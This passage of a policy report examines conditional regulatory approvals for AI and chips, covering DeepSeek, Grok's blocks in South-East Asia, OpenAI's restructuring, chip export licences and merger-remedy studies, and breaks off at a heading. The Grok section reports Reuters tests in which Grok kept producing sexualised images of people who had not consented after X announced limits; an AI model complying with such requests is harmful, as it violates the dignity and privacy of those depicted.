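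Christakis and Raj attribute the difference mainly to leverage. The Korean commission had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, so DeepSeek had reason to take it seriously, and DeepSeek may also have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. They also allow that a company of fewer than 200 people may have been unable to deal with a dozen regulators at once. These explanations are hard to separate with only one company and two outcomes. Still, the Korean fixes show that DeepSeek could build at least some of what European regulators wanted.

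### Grok in South-East Asia

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026. Users of Musk's social network X, which has Grok built in, had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, says Indonesia was the first state to intervene directly against Grok. Malaysia followed within a day, and then the Philippines.

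Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok within about two weeks, once X agreed to add safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would also restore access. Bloomberg's *Indonesia permits Elon Musk’s Grok to resume service after ban* (2026) reports that X wrote to the communications minister to say it had taken steps against misuse. AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that an official called the return conditional, and News Central's *Indonesia Lifts Ban on Musk’s Grok Chatbot* reports that he threatened a new suspension if officials found further violations.

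All three governments said they would keep monitoring, but it is less clear what they would check for, because the public accounts describe X's assurances only in general terms. X had announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on its network to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in countries where they were illegal.

Journalists ran the kind of test that would have been useful from regulators. In January, after X had announced its new limits, Reuters reporters in the US and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Reuters reported in February that Grok had still complied with most of the requests, including in a second round of tests in late January.

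The reporters' test is a strong reason to doubt that an assurance from X settled the matter. It does not prove that X broke its word to Indonesia or Malaysia, because the reporters were elsewhere and X had said its limits would vary by country. An official could repeat the test from Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. Of the continuing promises in these cases, X's is probably the easiest to check, because a breach produces a picture that anyone can see.

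### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities in their states. To turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company, OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to sue. It had little time, because SoftBank had made part of its planned investment conditional on completing the change by the end of 2025.

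The deal closed in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a "statement of no objection", and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding. As in an American merger settlement, the officials agreed not to block the deal. Both published their terms, which Commerce did not do in the Anthropic case.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company's shares and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. A safety and security committee, which stays under the foundation, can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

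The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can observe all its meetings and receives the safety information directors get. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

These terms come closer to a structural remedy than anything Anthropic promised. They mostly set out who decides whether a model is safe, with little detail on what a safe model looks like. That avoids the measurement problem, but it makes the remedy depend on the independence of the people deciding. When the deal closed, almost every foundation director also sat on the company's board. The terms gave OpenAI one year to have at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who did not. That deadline came in late October 2026, and anyone can check whether OpenAI met it by comparing the two lists of directors.

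There is little public evidence about the rest. Delaware's listed terms do not require the committee to publish what it has reviewed or ordered. If OpenAI keeps releasing models without a halt, the models may have been safe enough, the committee may have quietly secured changes, or it may never have pushed very hard. The attorneys general can ask which it was. Kolter's observer seat also helps because it lets someone who is not a company director attend board meetings, though he reports to the foundation and not to the state.

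### Permits that a regulator can partly withdraw

In California, a company needs state permits to test driverless cars on public roads and to carry passengers in them. The permits set limits, such as where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the company must keep reporting collisions. The regulator can therefore respond to a problem by narrowing a permit instead of withdrawing it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to halve its fleet in August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. Cruise agreed. In October, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials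 said Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The company's driverless taxi business never recovered.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep driving on city streets, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The ban applied only where the problems had occurred, and most of Waymo's passengers could still get a ride.

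The Garante had nothing like this to use against a poor information campaign, and it would have helped, because a threat to withdraw all access is hard to believe when the breach is small. Regulators could divide access to an AI model too, by customer or by function. Lutnick divided it by customer when he let a list of approved institutions use Mythos 5 before anyone else, and Indonesia could in principle have allowed Grok's text answers while keeping its image tools blocked. Blocking a dangerous skill like hacking would be harder, because the same skill is used to find and fix bugs in ordinary software.

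Breaches are also easier to notice with cars. Police can see a car in a closed lane, and a collision leaves a record. Even so, establishing what Cruise's car had done required a video that Cruise held.

### Promises made for nothing in return

It is unclear whether companies keep promises better when they get market access in exchange. The nearest comparison is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, starting with seven companies in July 2023. The government gave them no licence or exemption in return. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

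*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. Companies earned points for what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The average score was a little over half the points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and zero for 11 of the 16 companies.

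A zero here means that Wang and her colleagues found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. A company may protect its model weights well but not disclose how, partly to avoid helping thieves. Wang and her colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form others can verify.

Nobody has scored the conditional approvals the way the White House commitments were scored, and five or six cases would be too few to compare averages. OpenAI in Italy and DeepSeek in South Korea did make a series of visible, dated changes within weeks, which the White House commitments did not require. They probably did so because they wanted their products back on the market. That incentive is strongest before a product returns, so it explains the early fixes better than anything the companies did later.

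### Which promises anyone can confirm

The best-documented successes are nearly all single actions, such as adding a privacy notice, a new form, or a button that keeps a user's words out of training. Even DeepSeek, at its least cooperative, complied when Greece's data protection authority ordered it in May 2025 to appoint a representative in the EU. It did so within a week, according to Christakis and Raj. They recommend that regulators concentrate on duties like this, which a company has either fulfilled or not.

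Duties that are easy to confirm get quick results, but a regulator who demands only those will miss much of the danger. Grok's harm came from how it responded to each request, and the same is true of a model that can help with hacking. On continuing duties to prevent such harm, the public record is mostly officials announcing that they will monitor the company. Korea planned inspections but said almost nothing about their results, and the South-East Asian governments left the publicly visible testing to reporters. Italy published a detailed judgment on its conditions, but the breach it punished was a failure to run a required advertising campaign.

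## Chip export licences granted on conditions

Since 2025 the US government has been granting permission to export AI chips in exchange for promises, several of which concern what happens to the chips after the seller has shipped them. A chip maker can't change or switch off a processor it has already sold to a data centre in Malaysia, whereas a company that runs a chatbot can do either after a regulator complains.

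The main seller is Nvidia, the American company whose chips many AI developers use to train and run their models. The most contested buyers are in China. The US restricts sales there because it fears the chips would strengthen China's military and AI industry.

### A share of the revenue

On 11 August 2025, President Trump said he had negotiated "a little deal" with Nvidia and AMD. The government had earlier banned sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China, but would now allow them in return for 15% of the proceeds. Four days later, six Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking who had taken part in the negotiation, how officials would assess the fee and where the money would go, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025).

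They also doubted that the deal was legal, because federal law provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. A government lawyer might reply that a share of later sales is not a charge for considering an application, but that distinction seems weak when the payment was a condition of approval. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to challenge the fee in court, but they wanted the licences.

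Washington's 15% cut did not reduce any danger the H20 posed in Chinese hands. If the chip was harmless, the government had no security reason to hold up the sale in the first place. The senators had a point when they called the payment "a commission on a sale", because a percentage gives the government a small financial interest in approving more exports.

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, this time for a 25% fee. Senate Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick which statutes allowed the fee, in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The export rule his department issued in January 2026 contains no payment term. The money was instead to come from a 25% tariff, which a presidential proclamation of 14 January put on some advanced chips entering the US, including the H200. The export rule requires a laboratory in the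 US to test the chips for security purposes before they go to China. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, so testing them in the US also makes them subject to the tariff.

### The terms for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that Kessler runs, used to presume it would refuse a licence to sell such chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers each application individually if the chip falls below two performance limits and the exporter certifies that a list of conditions is met. Officials can still refuse an application that meets the conditions.

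| Condition | Purpose | Who knows whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of a chip to China and Macau stay within half the computing power shipped to US customers in that chip | Limit China's computing power; protect American supply | Exporter |
| Exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity they need | Protect American supply | Exporter |
| An independent US laboratory tests a sample from every shipment | Confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated | Exporter and laboratory |
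| No military, intelligence or weapons use | Security | Chinese customer |
| The customer screens remote users, and the exporter lists those with ties to China, Russia and six other places | Security | Chinese customer |
| A customer that rents out computing power does not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission | Security | Chinese customer and its clients |

The laboratory resembles a merger's monitoring trustee in that the exporter pays it, it may have no other stake in the sale, and the bureau can disqualify it at any time. But its work ends before the chips leave the US. The rule creates no equivalent role in China, though the bureau says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

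Nvidia can count its own shipments but can't easily see who is logging in to a data centre in Shanghai. To address remote access, the rule requires the exporter to obtain a description of the customer's screening procedures and a list of intended remote users, and to pass both to the bureau. Much of the security evidence is therefore reported by the customer about itself and submitted by an exporter with an interest in making the sale.

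There is little evidence yet of how these conditions work in practice. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview on 30 April 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese chip market had "dropped to zero", according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). If he was right, hardly any licensed H200s had reached China more than three months after the rule took effect.

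### Licences for Gulf buyers

The government has also licensed sales to the Gulf, where the main worry is that China could get access to the chips through the buyers. In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

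The conditions on G42's and Humain's licences are meant to improve security, but the announcement didn't spell them out, so outsiders can't check whether the companies have met them. Both companies have a reason to comply that a smuggler lacks, because they are building large data centres and will want more chips, and the US can refuse their next order.

### Chips that reached China without a licence

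The fullest public evidence about where chips go after a sale comes from criminal cases. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China, as the Justice Department announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All three had ties to Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and one was a co-founder. In December, a new indictment added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

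Warren's letter values the servers at about $510 million, while Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) describes the charges as involving billions of dollars' worth. The two figures may not cover the same shipments. Warren also cites a case over $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that the defendants exported or tried to export, and another over chips that went through Malaysia and Thailand.

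Prosecutors allege that the defendants in these cases sent chips to China with no licence at all, not that they broke the H200 conditions. But the cases do test whether an exporter can find out from its customers where the chips will go and who will use them, which the conditions rely on. In the Super Micro case, the alleged conspirators included a founder of one of Nvidia's direct customers. If the charges are true, asking that customer to fill in a form about diversion would not have helped much.

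Warren, a Democrat, and her Republican colleague Jim Banks asked Lutnick in March to investigate whether Huang had misled the officials who granted Nvidia's licences. They cited two remarks Huang made to reporters in 2025, while Nvidia was seeking permission to sell to China. In one, he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tons. In the other, he said buyers knew diversion was not allowed and "monitor themselves very carefully".

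The second remark probably matters more for licensing, because an official who believed it would have good reason to accept a customer's promise to screen its own users. It is harder to show that Huang's remarks misled the department as a whole. He made them to reporters, and the department already had its own evidence from a case its investigators had opened in 2024 into one of Nvidia's large customers in South-East Asia.

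### Megaspeed and the Huang affair

That customer was Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore. Press reports cited in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) say that one of its executives, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. She is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

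In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the two departments took the unusual step of describing a live investigation into Megaspeed. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese report, relays the details. Commerce opened its case after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring semiconductor shipments. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. Also in June, American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the case, which became a criminal investigation.

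Nvidia could therefore still sell to Megaspeed for at least five months after officials became suspicious. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Prosecutors had announced no charges against the company by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a compilation of press reports and official documents. The compilation also reports that Singapore asked the US for help with its own inquiry in September 2025 and complained that it got "limited information or assistance".

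The case became a scandal in autumn 2026, when The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had found a close relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. Later reports described an affair, which the Associated Press could not independently confirm (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's future uncertain as Megaspeed pledges to cooperate*, 2026). China denied trying to entrap Jensen Huang, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security.

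Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom*). Four days later, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described a new export rule as the first policy response to the scandal around him. Nvidia's board heard from senior US officials, concluded that he posed no national security risk, and unanimously reinstated him on 23 November (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

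Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that he also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into its export-control compliance. No public evidence shows that the relationship caused any chip to reach China, but the reports raise doubts about how far officials should rely on a seller's judgment of its own customers.

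Officials' dealings with Nvidia have also come under suspicion. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of a New York Times account based on unnamed officials, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had given permission. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", which the department says it did.

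### Remote access through data centres abroad

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. Inspectors who visit the data centre can count the chips, but they learn little from this about who has been using them.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

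The rule sets that threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. A chip at the limit in the January rule scores 21,000, so the threshold equals about 570 such chips. Operators can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked sites, because the rule adds those sites together. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

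Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's lawyers say some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable. Because officials see a higher risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule also requires licences for chip sales to those countries, except sales to qualifying American-owned buyers.

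The duty depends on what the seller knows, but existing bureau guidance, which Warren quotes in her letter, partly offsets any advantage in not asking. A company that goes ahead despite warning signs it can't explain risks being treated as though it knew, and deliberately ignoring bad news can increase its punishment.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, not the bureau itself, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). This arrangement may be a sign that the White House had lost some confidence in the bureau after the Megaspeed reports, though the announcement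 gives no reason for it.

### Promising what someone else will do

The January rule puts two very different kinds of promise in the same certification. Nvidia can keep its promise about shipment volumes by counting, but its promise about screening depends on what its customers do. If a Chinese data centre shows Nvidia a sound screening procedure and then lets a military laboratory log in, Nvidia's certification turns out to be wrong even if the company did everything the rule asked. Punishing Nvidia would be harsh, and American officials have little power over the data centre that broke the promise, because it is in China.

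There is still a case for holding the seller responsible, since it chooses its customers and can stop supplying them. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the month after Commerce asked for its records. But sellers may be slow to give up good customers. Warren noted in June that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner, more than two months after the charges. Prosecutors had charged three individuals, not the company, so Nvidia may have thought it unfair to drop Super Micro.

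The November rule deals with this better because it also puts duties on data centre operators, who know who their users are. The US can punish a foreign operator by cutting off its chip supply. That threat should work on an operator that is still expanding, but much less well on one that already has all the chips it wants.

AI companies that run their models on servers they control are in a stronger position than chip makers because they can cut off access. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, and it can also cut off a single customer. It can therefore promise to suspend a suspicious user or report one to the government, and keep that promise without anyone else's help. However, it can't guarantee that approved customers will never misuse a model or share their access. A developer that releases its model weights for download has less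 control because, like a chip maker, it can't take back what others already have.

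## What studies of merger remedies found

Some merger authorities have checked how the promises they accepted turned out, but less often than one might expect. In *Defining Remedy Success*, Osinski (2020) could point to dozens of published studies of mergers but only three that tested a remedy. All three looked at divestitures, meaning sales of part of the business.

Most of the evidence on promises about conduct comes from authorities reviewing their own decisions. The main exception is a price comparison by the economist John Kwoka, which two FTC economists have criticized.

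### Kwoka's comparison of prices

Kwoka, of Northeastern University, gathered published studies of what happened to prices after American mergers. Most compare price changes for a product the merger affected with those for a similar product it didn't affect. If petrol prices rise 8% in cities where the merging companies used to compete and 5% elsewhere, the researcher attributes the extra three percentage points to the merger.

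Kwoka then used public records to work out what the authorities had done about each merger. His 2015 book covers 42 mergers and a few joint ventures and similar deals. According to his 2016 slides, prices rose by an average of 7.2% across all the mergers. They rose by 7.1% where the companies had divested assets and by 16% where they had promised to behave in certain ways. Kwoka counts a remedy as effective only if prices do not rise, so on these figures both kinds failed, and promises failed badly.

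The averages come from very few cases. *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (Vita, 2018) counts six mergers with divestitures and four with conduct remedies. Kwoka later conceded that three of his cases did not belong in the sample, because the original studies had not measured the effect of the remedy. Dropping one of them, a merger of the microfilm makers Xidex and Kalvar, cut the divestiture average from about 7% to 5.6%. Kwoka's *Reviving Merger Control* (2018) gives a corrected average of a little over 13% for conduct remedies and describes the number of cases behind it as "very small".

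The FTC economists Michael Vita and F. David Osinski published their main critique as *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. They wrote in a personal capacity but had some stake in the argument, since Kwoka was accusing their agency of being too lenient. They objected that some of his cases dated from the 1970s and that other agencies, such as the Transportation Department, had handled several. Their more serious objection was to how he calculated his averages.

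Combining studies in this way is called meta-analysis. The usual method gives more weight to precise estimates than to rough ones. If study *i* finds a price change *xᵢ* with a standard error *sᵢ* (a measure of how far off the estimate is likely to be), then in the simplest version:

average = Σ(*xᵢ*/*sᵢ*²) ÷ Σ(1/*sᵢ*²)

standard error of the average = 1 ÷ √Σ(1/*sᵢ*²)

If one study finds a 20% price rise with a standard error of 10 points, and another finds a 2% rise with a standard error of 2 points, their plain average is 11%. The weighted average is about 2.7%, because the first study is imprecise and gets little weight. Kwoka did not weight his cases this way. He also gave no standard errors for his averages, so readers can't tell whether the gap between 7% and 16% is due to chance.

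In his 2017 reply to the critique, as Vita quotes it, Kwoka called this weighting "infeasible for these types of studies". One difficulty is that a single merger study often produces several estimates, and the researcher has to decide how to combine them. Vita answered that economists routinely deal with this problem, and that the textbook Kwoka preferred recommends the same weighting. Kwoka also acknowledged that some of his findings "do not permit standard statistical testing". Vita responded that a sample too small for testing cannot support sweeping conclusions either.

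Vita's position in this exchange is more convincing, because with four cases, one unusual merger could account for most of the gap. But while his argument removes a piece of evidence that conduct remedies fail, it provides no evidence that they work.

Kwoka's slides also report a contrasting result from Europe. Researchers at the University of East Anglia applied his method to 27 EU mergers and found that prices rose by 5.1% after mergers cleared without conditions, but by only 0.6% after mergers with remedies. The comparison combines all types of remedy, so it doesn't show how promises did on their own.

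### Why a raw comparison misleads

Even a much bigger sample would not solve the problem that authorities choose different remedies for different mergers. Arnold & Porter's *Conduct Merger Remedies* (2011) reports that 18 of 19 US settlements of horizontal mergers, those between direct competitors, required divestitures in fiscal years 2010 and 2011. Authorities accepted promises about conduct mainly in vertical mergers, in which a company buys a supplier or a customer.

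The problem remains even though Kwoka's sample consists of horizontal deals. If horizontal mergers nearly always get divestitures, the few that get promises instead are probably unusual. His slides give the example of two airlines that compete on a handful of routes. Nobody could run one of those routes profitably without the rest of the network, so the authority has nothing sensible to make the airlines sell.

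Suppose merger A would raise prices by 20% without a remedy, and a promise reduces that to 13%. Merger B would raise prices by 6%, and a divestiture doesn't change that. Comparing only the final price rises makes the divestiture look much better, even though only the promise reduced the rise.

Comparisons with mergers that had no remedy have the same problem, because authorities demand remedies for the mergers they expect to cause harm. Kwoka observes that prices rose about as much after mergers with divestitures as after mergers cleared without remedies, and he counts this against divestitures. But if the mergers that worried authorities turned out no worse than the ones they thought harmless, the remedies may have worked.

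To judge a remedy, one would ideally know how the same merger would have gone without it. One of the three studies Osinski lists tried to estimate this for a Swedish beer merger by simulating prices without the divestitures and comparing them with actual prices. It found that the divestitures had held prices down, though that result depends on the simulation being right. None of the three studies makes such an estimate for a promise about conduct.

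Other researchers have used share prices. If investors expect a merger to let companies in the market charge more, shares in rival companies should rise. If they expect the merged company to become more efficient, rivals' shares should fall. *EU Merger Remedies*, which takes this approach, concludes that the European Commission did not always impose remedies appropriately. But share prices only reflect what investors expected at the time, so they are little use for checking whether a company broke its promise four years later.

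### Authorities' reviews of their own remedies

The FTC's 2017 study of its orders from 2006 to 2012 reached much more positive conclusions than Kwoka's. Staff examined 50 orders as case studies, sent questionnaires to companies that had bought divested businesses in other cases, and reviewed 24 pharmaceutical orders. In the case studies, every divestiture of an ongoing business succeeded, and so did most divestitures of a more limited set of assets. The FTC (2017) wrote that remedies for vertical mergers also "achieved their remedial goals".

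The study covered few conduct remedies, and staff judged them by an easier test than Kwoka's. Several relied on firewalls, which are rules that stop one part of a merged company from passing rivals' secrets to another part. For these, according to the study's method as quoted by Osinski, staff looked at, among other things, whether the companies "effectively monitored and enforced" the firewalls. A company could do well on that test while its customers paid more. In *Reviving Merger Control*, Kwoka dismisses the study's favourable verdict on conduct remedies because he considers its method flawed.

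Osinski uses a casino merger in St Louis to show that whether a remedy succeeded can depend on whether its purpose was to preserve competition or to leave customers no worse off. The FTC made Pinnacle Entertainment sell one of its casinos there. The casino did worse under its new owner, which suggests that the sale did not fully replace the lost competition. But the merged company's casinos became more popular without noticeably worsening the odds for gamblers, and total gambling in the city went up, so customers seem to have been no worse off.

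The most detailed review of promises is *Merger Remedies Study* (Kopke, Kraak and colleagues, 2005), in which European Commission staff examined 96 remedies from 40 decisions that the Commission made between 1996 and 2000. They relied mainly on interviews with the companies involved, the buyers of divested businesses and the trustees. They judged the effectiveness of 85 remedies and rated 57% effective, 24% partly effective, 7% ineffective and the rest unclear.

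Only ten of the 96 remedies relied mainly on a promise to give other companies access. Four of these covered infrastructure, five covered technology or intellectual property, and one ended an exclusive agreement. Half of the ten proved unnecessary, or at least later events never confirmed the need for them, mostly because markets did not develop as the Commission had expected. In three of the infrastructure cases, the Commission feared that the companies would dominate a new market that then failed to take off. A simple count of kept promises would include these remedies as successes, even though they did not prevent any harm.

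The fourth infrastructure promise worked. The companies published their prices and dropped a fee that had kept smaller competitors out, and access became much cheaper. Both steps were easy to define, and competitors could see whether the companies had taken them.

Promises to license technology did worse. In one case, the companies offered licences to anyone who wanted one and granted more than expected, but several licensees said the terms were too restrictive for them to compete, and high prices deterred others. In two cases, the Commission hoped a licence would create a new competitor, but neither licensee managed to compete. One licensee was already the merged company's only competitor and a major customer, and it used the licence only to bargain for better terms.

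Kopke and colleagues also describe a European case in which the merging companies promised open access to infrastructure that a joint-venture partner operated. The partner was not bound by the commitments, and the trustee had no contact with it and had to rely on the merging companies' own reports. This hardly mattered, because the feared harm never occurred. The H200 export conditions have a similar weakness, since Nvidia has to certify how a Chinese data centre will screen its users.

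Kopke and colleagues had so few cases that they offered only limited conclusions about access promises. They also had trouble finding the right people to interview, because a promise of access may be for anyone who wants it, while a divestiture has a specific buyer. This problem would be worse for AI safety, where most of the people a promise protects don't know it exists.

Kwoka notes in *Reviving Merger Control* that Britain's CMA has to evaluate at least two old cases a year, a duty American agencies do not have. The CMA's published evaluations include the 2007 merger of the waste companies Stericycle and Sterile Technologies Group, which had to sell plants, and the 2009 merger of the herbicide suppliers Nufarm and AH Marks, which had to transfer data and intellectual property. In a set of slides, Kwoka also lists a 2010 British review alongside European and Canadian ones, and says most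 of these concluded that remedies work, especially structural ones. Case studies like these can explain why a remedy went wrong, but there are too few to give a reliable failure rate for promises about conduct.

A more recent European study covers antitrust cases, where the Commission acts against a company's existing conduct rather than a merger. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the Fix* (2025), two-thirds of the purely behavioural remedies were partly or completely ineffective, while the much rarer structural ones worked. The researchers catalogued 108 decisions, 63 of them with remedies, but studied only twelve cases in depth, according to a presentation by the economics consultancy NERA. So the two-thirds figure probably rests on a handful of remedies. Companies in antitrust cases may also be less willing to cooperate, because the authority is trying to change conduct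 they already profit from.

### From scepticism back to settlements

American policy has swung back and forth on rather thin evidence. In 2011 the Justice Department issued a guide that was more open to conduct remedies, and it used them in several large vertical mergers around that time, including Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal. In 2018 the department's antitrust chief, Makan Delrahim, withdrew the guide. He called conduct remedies "fundamentally regulatory" because they require the government to keep supervising a company. In its 2020 manual, the department said it strongly preferred structural remedies, which it described as "clean and certain" (Davis Polk, *Mergers Remedies Guide*, 2023).

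The agencies did not entirely follow their own advice. Kwoka (2020), in *Conduct Remedies, with 2020 Hindsight*, points to a 2019 case in which the FTC let the owner of the retailer Staples buy Essendant, an office-supplies wholesaler. Essendant also supplied Staples's competitors, so the FTC required a firewall to keep information about those competitors' customers away from Staples. The same year, the Justice Department let the mobile networks T-Mobile and Sprint merge on the condition that they help the satellite TV company Dish become a replacement competitor. Dish had no wireless network, and at first it would resell T-Mobile's service.

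Officials then turned against divestitures too, after some embarrassing failures. When the supermarket chain Albertsons bought Safeway, the company that took over many of the divested shops went bankrupt, and Albertsons bought 33 of them back. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said remedies "too often miss the mark" and that in most cases the department should simply try to block a harmful merger. Kwoka writes in *Revisiting Structural Remedies* that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, took a similar view. Kwoka and Waller, in *Fix It or Forget It*, had proposed accepting no conduct remedies, and only those divestitures that companies had made or committed to before filing for approval.

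Critics thought this went too far. American Action Forum's *Despite Success, Merger Remedies Face Increased Skepticism at Antitrust Agencies* pointed out that the FTC's own 2017 study had found most remedies successful. That finding is decent evidence for divestitures, which made up most of the study, but much weaker evidence for promises about conduct.

The policy changed again in 2025 under Ferguson, the new FTC chairman. His reasons, given in his statement on the Synopsys merger, were that the agency has limited resources and that a good settlement can protect competition without the cost and risk of a trial. He still distrusted behavioural remedies, so the US returned mostly to divestitures.

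Britain moved further towards accepting promises. The CMA cleared the Vodafone and Three merger in December 2024 based on the investment and pricing commitments, and its 2025 guidance left more room for similar deals. The government had been pressing regulators to support economic growth and replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025. Neither the British nor the American change seems to have come from new evidence that companies keep their promises.

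### When promises about conduct make sense

The case for behavioural remedies is strongest in vertical mergers. Suppose a drinks company buys its bottler to save money on distribution. Selling the bottler would solve any competition problem but give up the savings. A promise to keep treating rival drinks fairly could in principle prevent the harm and preserve the savings. Kwoka would reply that authorities have often been too quick to believe in those savings.

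Promises may also work well in regulated industries, because an agency that already supervises a telephone company or an electricity grid has the staff and data to check whether the company keeps them. Short-term promises are also easier to defend. The companies Kopke and colleagues interviewed consistently wanted clauses that let the Commission review access promises later, and one three-year promise ended when nobody needed it any more.

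Structural remedies are also less distinct from conduct remedies than they look, because a company that sells a factory may have to supply the buyer with parts for a while or help it learn a manufacturing process. *What Past Agency Actions Say About Complexity in Merger Remedies* argues that these duties are as hard to define and monitor as any other promise about conduct.

Kwoka's main objection is that a conduct remedy, unlike a divestiture, requires the merged company to act against its own interests for years, and he expects it to look for ways around the terms. The authority has less information than the company and isn't set up to supervise it day to day. His most striking example is Live Nation, which repeatedly broke the promises it made when it merged with Ticketmaster.

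He is also scathing about how hard the rules are to write. When Google bought the flight-search company ITA in 2011, the firewall allowed employees who knew rivals' secrets to move to other jobs in the company. They could even use what they remembered, as long as they hadn't deliberately memorised it for that purpose, so a breach would be very hard to prove.

These arguments are more reliable than Kwoka's price averages because they don't depend on four cases, and they explain failures that other researchers found by different methods, such as the technology licences that nobody could use. They also suggest when a promise might work. According to Kwoka's slides, conduct remedies are likely to be more effective when the product is simple and standardised, the company keeps the relevant units separate, outsiders monitor compliance, and technology doesn't change too fast.

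### Applying the record to AI safety

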